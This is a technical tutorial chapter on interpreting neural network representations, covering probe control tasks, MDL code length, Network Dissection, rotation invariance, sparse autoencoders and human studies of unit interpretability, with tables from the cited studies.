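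A linear probe can be more useful here if it predicts what the teacher would add. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, took several layers of DINOv2 and isolated the part of each that a linear regression could not predict from the layer below. They then fitted another linear regression to predict this part from the activations of a SiT-B/2 trained without alignment. After 400,000 steps, the generator's activations explained about 20% of the variation in what layer 3 adds, but less than 5% for layers 9 and 12. What they call the recoverability gap is

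gap = 1 − R² / R²_max

where R² is the share explained on new images and R²_max is the best value for any of the teacher layers.

To test the gap as a predictor, they did 14 short training runs, each aligning one target from the teacher with one layer of the generator. They ranked the runs by improvement in FID and compared this ranking with several predictors, measured at three points in training. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for the gap, but −0.40 to −0.01 for the accuracy of a class probe on the generator's layer. LDS also predicted poorly, at −0.40 to 0.15, although they measured it on the generator, whereas the 27-encoder study measured it on the teacher. General similarity between the two layers had a correlation of about −0.8, so alignment tended to help less when the generator already resembled the teacher.

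The gap is useful for choosing a teacher layer, but not for choosing where in the generator to attach the loss. For DINOv2's last layer, the gap changed by less than 0.02 across the generator's layers, while the benefit of alignment more than doubled between layers 2 and 6.

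## Control tasks: how much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy depends on what it learns from the labels as well as on the information in the layer. Using the same kind of probe at every layer makes the comparison fairer, but a probe can memorise the labels more easily at some layers than at others.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels at all. Take d + 1 activation vectors in d dimensions, in general position, meaning that no single hyperplane contains all of them. Give each vector h_i an arbitrary label y_i, either +1 or −1. A probe that outputs exactly these labels must satisfy

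w·h_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, d + 1

Fitting a linear probe exactly to d + 1 examples with d-dimensional activations means solving d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the offset b). For points in general position, these equations always have a solution. A probe on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-2-7B can therefore perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss to 4,097 examples. With twice as many examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings.

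Held-out testing exposes this kind of fit when each example's label comes from its own coin toss, because the training labels then contain no information about new examples and test accuracy is about 50%. It does not help when what the probe memorised appears again in the test set. Suppose each word gets one coin toss, which sets its label wherever it occurs. A probe that can recognise the word from its activations can memorise the list of labels and do well on new sentences, although the labels mean nothing. Splitting the data by word instead of by sentence prevents this, because no test word then appears in training.

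Held-out testing also misses any cue that accompanies the label in the training and test sets alike.

### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the coin toss per word into a test for probes. Their real task was to predict parts of speech in a collection of news text with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. They then defined

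selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. These are the results for the first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
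| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so almost all of the extra capacity went into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly zeroing some of their inputs during training, mostly failed to make the nonlinear probes more selective.

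Even the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the meaningless tags correctly. The counting argument helps explain this. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so if each word had one fixed vector, a linear probe could assign arbitrary tags to 1,025 different words. The thousand most common words make up a large part of English text.

Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control version. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Its higher accuracy on the real task may still come from syntactic information that the bilinear probe cannot extract.

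### Two layers of ELMo, two rankings

Which layer looks best can also depend on whether we measure accuracy or selectivity. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two recurrent layers with an untrained recurrent layer running on ELMo's trained word vectors. All three rows are for the linear probe.

| Layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
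| ELMo, first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points more accurate, but the second is 5.4 points more selective, only because it does 6 points worse on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that this makes its usual tag easier to guess. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained one, so accuracy alone could suggest that training had taught it almost nothing about parts of speech.

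The first layer is still the better choice for building a tagger on frozen ELMo activations, because probes tag more words correctly there, and recognising a word is a legitimate way to find its part of speech. Selectivity matters more for finding where the network represents parts of speech separately from the words themselves. Even then it is indirect evidence, because a layer can become more selective just by making words harder to recognise. The ranking of the layers also depends on the task. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was less accurate on the second layer than on the first (84.5% against 89.7%) and slightly less selective.

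*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the related objection that control accuracy measures the layer as well as the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a model with random weights. Researchers still use selectivity, however. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of raw accuracy to follow 12 properties of words and sentences through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models.

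### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random layers made handwritten digits easier to classify in Alain and Bengio's small network, and they can do the same for text. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed recurrent networks trained on several tasks and one with random weights. The probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted parts of speech. They trained it on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1%. The figures below are accuracies for each network's first recurrent layer. The autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, and the baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

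| Network | All labels (%) | 10% of labels (%) | 1% of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading in both directions | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Autoencoder | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag (no network) | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, training the language model seems to have raised accuracy by only 3 points. When the probe had 1% of the labels, the gain was 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the baseline. Zhang and Bowman explain that untrained layers preserve which words are nearby, so a probe with enough examples can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones.

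Which network scored higher, the untrained one or the autoencoder, also depended on the amount of probe data. The untrained network was 1.9 points ahead when the probe used all the labels and 5.6 points behind when it used 1% of them.

The most relevant result for choosing a layer is that probe accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second even in the untrained network (93.7% versus 90.5%). So a first-layer peak in a trained network does not show that training put part-of-speech information there, unless the untrained copy lacks that peak.

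### Counting the bits

Restricting the probe's size and restricting its training data both test how much effort it takes to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine effort and accuracy in one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Suppose that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree in advance on a type of probe and exactly how to train it. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K classes. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way through all S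 blocks. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step. If a probe can learn the labels from a few examples, it predicts the later blocks well and the code is short. If it has to memorise each word separately, every new word costs extra bits.

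They applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and control tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the 950,028 training tags without any model would take just over 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
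| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word always has the same random tag but can have more than one real tag. For example, "love" may be a noun or a verb. The code for the random tags was still 1.7 times as long, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them.

Code length ranks the first layer above the second, while selectivity again ranks the second higher (7.9 against 5.6). Accuracy hardly separates the two layers. The first led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Their code lengths differed clearly across all five seeds. Code length is the more useful guide when labels are scarce, because it is shorter for layers from which a probe can learn with few examples.

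### Is the more accurate probe simply better?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the activations R and the tag T. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(R; T) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a closer estimate of the information the activations carry about the tag. One should therefore use the best probe one can train, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a layer that encodes the answer. Penalising memorisation is also a mistake on this view, because a lookup table is the ideal solution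 to a control task and knowing individual words is a large part of knowing a language.

They then show that this definition makes probing rather pointless. If no two sentences produce identical vectors in BERT, one could in principle work out the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. The same argument applies to any layer that keeps different inputs distinct, so perfect probes would be equally accurate at all such layers.

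Their measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. True mutual information could not be lower for BERT, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The estimates must therefore reflect what a probe can learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

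Xu and colleagues give such a definition, usable information, for a reader limited to a family V of predictors. Each V defines its own quantity, so a larger V doesn't give a better measurement of the same one. With a linear V, the curve need not be flat. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimation error shrinks with more examples and grows with the complexity of V, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

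This reply answers the argument for ever larger probes, but part of Pimentel and colleagues' advice still holds. Once V is chosen to match whatever will read the layer, the best-fitting probe in V gives the best estimate.

*Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of the measure, which discounts what other attributes already reveal. With the word itself as the attribute, it would measure how much information the activations add beyond the word. That addresses the worry about word identity more directly than random tags do.

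### When the label coincides with the format

None of these measures detects a cue that always accompanies the label. An easy cue gives high accuracy, good selectivity and a short code.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a clear example. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 for each of three kinds of reasoning:

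- Deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions with four answer options.
- Inductive problems came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options.
- Abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, came from αNLI and have two options.

Linear probes predicted the kind of reasoning from the activations at the last token of the prompt, with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Cross-validation rules out overfitting as the explanation, even though a probe with 5,120 dimensions could fit any labels on so few training examples. But the probe may still be recognising the dataset, since each kind of reasoning came from only one dataset, and a probe for the dataset also reached 100%. The number of options was not the only cue, because accuracy stayed nearly perfect with only the four-option datasets.

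Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. But the test would have come out about the same even if the model represented kinds of reasoning perfectly. Removing the dataset makes the average activation almost the same for all three datasets, and therefore for all three labels. When every class has the same average, a linear probe's cross-entropy is lowest with all its weights at zero, so the probe can only guess. They concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leave for future work a milder test that removes only the number of options and the response length. Their data show that the 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning,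 but they don't show that the model lacks them.

A better design varies the label and the format independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat requests. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

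| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Informal test prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize the layout of benchmark questions. Prompt length did not explain this, because Devbunova had matched it in the training data. Tone did not explain it either, since the probe still classified chat requests as chat when they were rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout. The error on rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers reported, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided it.

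The second probe did much better, but it may not detect testing either. All its chat requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection, ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT topics. When Devbunova tried it on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified none of them as tests.

### Checks for a probe curve

1. Split the data by whatever the probe could memorise. For labels on words, keep all occurrences of a word in the same set. If the examples come from several datasets, hold out a whole dataset. When this is impossible because each class has its own dataset, the curve cannot separate the label from the dataset.

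2. Draw the curve for an untrained copy of the network as well. A peak that appears in both curves may come from the architecture.

3. Fit a baseline without the network, using only simple properties of the input, such as the word's most frequent tag or the length and layout of the prompt.

4. Run a control task at every layer, because layers differ in how easily a probe can memorise from them. If the most accurate layer also has the highest control accuracy, decide whether recognising the input is acceptable for the purpose.

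5. Repeat the comparison with less training data and several random seeds, or compute code lengths. Distrust a ranking of layers that changes with the seed.

6. Test the probe on examples where the suspected cue and the label disagree, such as chat requests in benchmark format.

None of these checks shows whether the network uses the information.

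## Network Dissection: same accuracy, different meaning

Probe accuracy describes a layer as a whole and doesn't show what its individual units respond to. One layer may have separate units for lamps and horses, while a second layer has only units that respond to mixtures of many things. If the second layer is a rotated copy of the first, linear probes can do equally well on both.

### Labelling a unit

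In a convolutional network, a unit usually means a channel, which applies one filter at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled these units automatically. They combined several datasets into one, Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. For each unit, the method works as follows.

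1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled areas, totalled over all the images.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

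A layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that its units detect, so ten units that detect lamps add only one to the score. Network Dissection does not fit anything to the labels, whereas a probe can combine all the units in whatever way best predicts the label.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the marked regions cover 0.5% of all pixels and horses cover 1%. If x is the share of pixels that are both, a unit passes when x / (0.015 − x) exceeds 0.04, so x must exceed about 0.00058. This means only about 11.5% of the marked area has to lie on horses, compared with 1% by chance, so a "horse detector" may respond mostly to other things. With marked regions of the same size, no unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels, even if every marked pixel lies on that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the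 order of the networks.

Network Dissection also reports how people judged the labels. In the last convolutional layer (conv5) of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

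The labels describe only a unit's strongest responses. In a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) loosened the 0.5% threshold for one unit that detected paintings and another that detected horses. Both units then matched the colour brown best.

### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues asked whether single units look more meaningful than other directions in activation space. Their default hypothesis was that any direction would look just as meaningful, because Szegedy and colleagues had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

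Network Dissection took the conv5 activations of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and multiplied the 256 numbers at each position by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights of typical size 1/16. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

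The new units do not mean nothing, but their meanings are mixed. Suppose h1 responds to lamps and h2 to water, and rotate by 45 degrees:

r1 = (h1 + h2)/√2, r2 = (h2 − h1)/√2

Unit r1 responds to both lamps and water. On the old layer, a linear probe for lamps has weights (1, 0). On the new layer, a probe with weights (1, −1)/√2 gives the same score, since (r1 − r2)/√2 = h1.

### Why a probe cannot notice

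The same holds for any rotation and any label. A rotation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, so

Wh + b = (WQᵀ)(Qh) + b

For every probe (W, b) on the original layer, the probe (WQᵀ, b) on the rotated layer gives the same scores for every input. Every probe on the rotated layer also has a matching probe on the original, so the best achievable loss is the same on both layers, whether the labels are real or Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The rotation also preserves cosine similarities and distances, so similarity maps and PCA plots don't reveal it either.

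Accuracy is blind to more than rotations. If A is any invertible matrix, it may stretch and skew the space as well, and still

Wh + b = (WA⁻¹)(Ah) + b

A weight penalty breaks this equality. Suppose the probe minimises cross-entropy plus λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A rotation leaves the penalty alone, because

‖WQᵀ‖² = tr(WQᵀQWᵀ) = tr(WWᵀ) = ‖W‖²

But if A multiplies the first activation by 10, the matching weight shrinks to a tenth and its penalty to a hundredth. The penalised probe can then rely on that activation with a smaller penalty, so its accuracy may change. If A only rotates the activations and multiplies them all by the same constant c, replacing λ with c²λ restores the equality.

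A penalty on the sum of *absolute* weights changes even under a pure rotation. In the lamp example, the sum rises from 1 to 1.41. The results of probing a random subset of units, as Alain and Bengio did to save memory, also depend on the axes, because a rotation changes the information the subset holds.

The rest of the network can also undo the rotation. If g is the part of the network after conv5, then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the original outputs from the rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues checked whether ordinary training finds such a solution. They froze a scene classifier up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the later layers from new random weights, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

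This works because the next layer begins with a weighted sum, which can absorb Qᵀ. It fails if the rotation comes before a nonlinearity. A ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating that input by 45 degrees as above gives (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), losing the information that the first number was positive. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the inputs to the nonlinearities of a small image classifier, froze the rotated layers and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. The claim of equal accuracy therefore applies to a nonlinearity's outputs, which are what probes read, but not to its inputs.

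### Detectors and accuracy in trained networks

A random rotation is artificial, and training might never produce anything like it, so Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets that they had trained on scenes in different ways. Three runs from different random initial weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. With batch normalisation, accuracy rose to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Standardising each unit separately does not itself rotate anything. Whatever the cause, choosing the more accurate network can mean choosing the one with fewer interpretable units.

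Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units, by contrast, produced a network that detected many more distinct concepts but was about half a percentage point less accurate. The researchers also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with simple averaging, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that counting distinct detectors may favour large networks. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, hardly increased the count.

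Bau and colleagues also compared a larger set of networks, training a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in a dataset called action40. Networks with more distinct object detectors did tend to be more accurate, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on other datasets.

This correlation does not contradict the rotation experiment, because training on a rich task may produce both useful information and interpretable units even though neither requires the other. Much of the correlation also comes from the difference between two groups, since networks trained with labels had more object detectors and higher accuracy than self-supervised ones. The correlation failed among the best networks, where a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet had the highest accuracy on action40 but fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on scenes. High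 accuracy is therefore a reason to look for interpretable units in a network, but it does not establish that the network has them.

### When a network's own axes are special

Network Dissection tests single units, so it misses any concept that several units represent together. A low count may mean that the features lie along other directions. Testing single units makes more sense for some architectures than for others.

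Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which changes of axes can pass through a nonlinearity. They looked for invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

Any A works if σ is the identity, but if σ is a ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. The ReLU therefore distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, which could lead training to align features with them.

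They tested the idea by repeating the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation lowered the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, it made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there, it raised the number. These last two networks had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so there were fewer for rotation to remove. Even so, the results show that Bau and colleagues' finding, that single units are more interpretable than random directions, holds in some layers but not in neural networks generally.

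Special axes can differ between networks. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different random initial weights and matched their units as well as possible. The matched units were not closely similar, and making the networks wider hardly improved the match.

Transformers are a harder case. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on the vector's entries individually, so in theory its axes should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined why in practice they are not. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors, and tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. A replication posted on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation.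 In it, a language model with 12 million parameters had no special axes when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. An axis can therefore stand out because of how the weights were updated, even if it represents no concept.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons for looking beyond single neurons: there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its axes, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few are active at once.

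An SAE is meant to find such directions. It reconstructs h as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z holds their strengths. Unlike a count of detectors, the reconstruction error does not depend on the axes, because the dictionary QD reconstructs the rotated activations Qh with the same error and the same z. An SAE could therefore in principle recover the same features from the original and the rotated conv5. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

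But sparsity does not guarantee meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on image models. Language models wrote an explanation of each feature from captions of image patches and the feature's activations, then used the explanation to predict its activations on other images. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and the researchers checked this score in a user study. Common measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated neither with the score nor with one another.

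Recent work has also partly revived the neuron as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. These neurons are in the MLP blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the finding fits Godfrey and colleagues' account. Some of the evidence for polysemanticity may have been misread. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much of it comes from neurons generalising across related patterns.

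### What top examples seem to show

People usually interpret a direction, whether it comes from a neuron, an SAE or a probe, by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and used the last layer's vector for each sentence. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to historical events introduced by a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking out or handing over objects.

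To see how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set was random or made up of top examples. Two annotators judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | They disagreed | Neither saw one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
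| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns are real in that random sentences rarely show them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest in a given direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences are often neighbours and share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction as a whole. Some patterns came from the annotators, who differed widely in how many they found.

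Bolukbasi and colleagues did find directions with a more general meaning. They split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far above chance.

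In AlexNet, random directions matched far fewer concepts than units did, whereas in BERT they looked just as meaningful. These results come from different architectures and different tests. Network Dissection compares a unit with labels over a whole dataset, while the annotators saw ten sentences. Zhou and colleagues found the same discrepancy between top examples and whole-dataset scores within AlexNet. The top patches for one combination of units consistently showed heads, but its IoU was lower than you would expect from those patches.

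A picture of a probe's direction needs the same caution. The ten highest-scoring inputs will probably look coherent, and an investigator who has just trained a probe for "songs" will readily see songs in them. Three precautions follow from the BERT results: taking top examples from several datasets, mixing in examples for random directions without telling the annotators which are which, and including inputs with mid-range scores.

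### Testing interpretability with people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well example images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models.

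The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all of them. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest model. Synthetic images, made by optimisation, helped people less than real images did.

Even the 80% depended on an easy test, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. For two of the models, the researchers instead took the new images from the 99th percentile of activation and the opposite end. Performance then fell sharply when the example images were real, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. People could use top examples to recognise other top examples, but learned little from them about how the unit behaves on other images.

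Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. The ResNet's original score was higher, at 83% compared with 80%, but the transformer scored further above its baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23.

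Their own study tests SAE features instead of single units, and doesn't ask participants to choose between two images. Participants saw a feature's top images, with heatmaps, and then either clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is chance, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

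| Model | Clicking | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located them least accurately and agreed least about what they were.

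Colin and colleagues compared these results with the accuracy of linear probes on the same models. The rank correlation between clicking scores and probe accuracy was −0.48 for ImageNet classes and −0.54 for segmentation. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish independence. All six correlations between the two probes and the three measures of interpretability were negative, the strongest at −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible. The data are still evidence against the idea that better probe results bring more understandable features.

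The best predictor of clicking scores was how tightly a feature's activation concentrates in one part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found no reliable one. Both results may be right, since the first compares model-wide averages of SAE features and the second compares individual units.

A feature that everyone describes the same way may still have no influence on the output, because its top images show only what occurs together with it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) therefore generates descriptions by giving a vision-language model a blank white image, steering one SAE feature in its image encoder, and asking the model what it sees.

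## BERT and Othello-GPT: testing whether decoded information is used

Researchers have intervened on two transformers to test whether the models use information that probes can decode, with different results. In BERT, a probe could tell where phrases begin and end, but removing that information from the last layer did not make the model worse at predicting words. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, and editing the board state encoded there changed which moves the model predicted.

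### Properties that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes decode only the properties that a network's task requires. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and could not help to tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many ordinary pairs. They repeated this for singular subjects and for singular objects.

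They then probed each network with sentences in which the property varied. The probe had one hidden layer, so it was not linear. The words that carried the property differed between its training and test sets. The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
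|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe's accuracy hardly depended on whether the property could have helped with the task. Much of that accuracy came from the word vectors, which already held grammatical information from earlier training on other text. But even with random initial vectors, accuracy stayed above chance and was about the same for both versions of the task. Holding tense constant also doesn't train a network to discard tense information, because no training example penalises keeping it.

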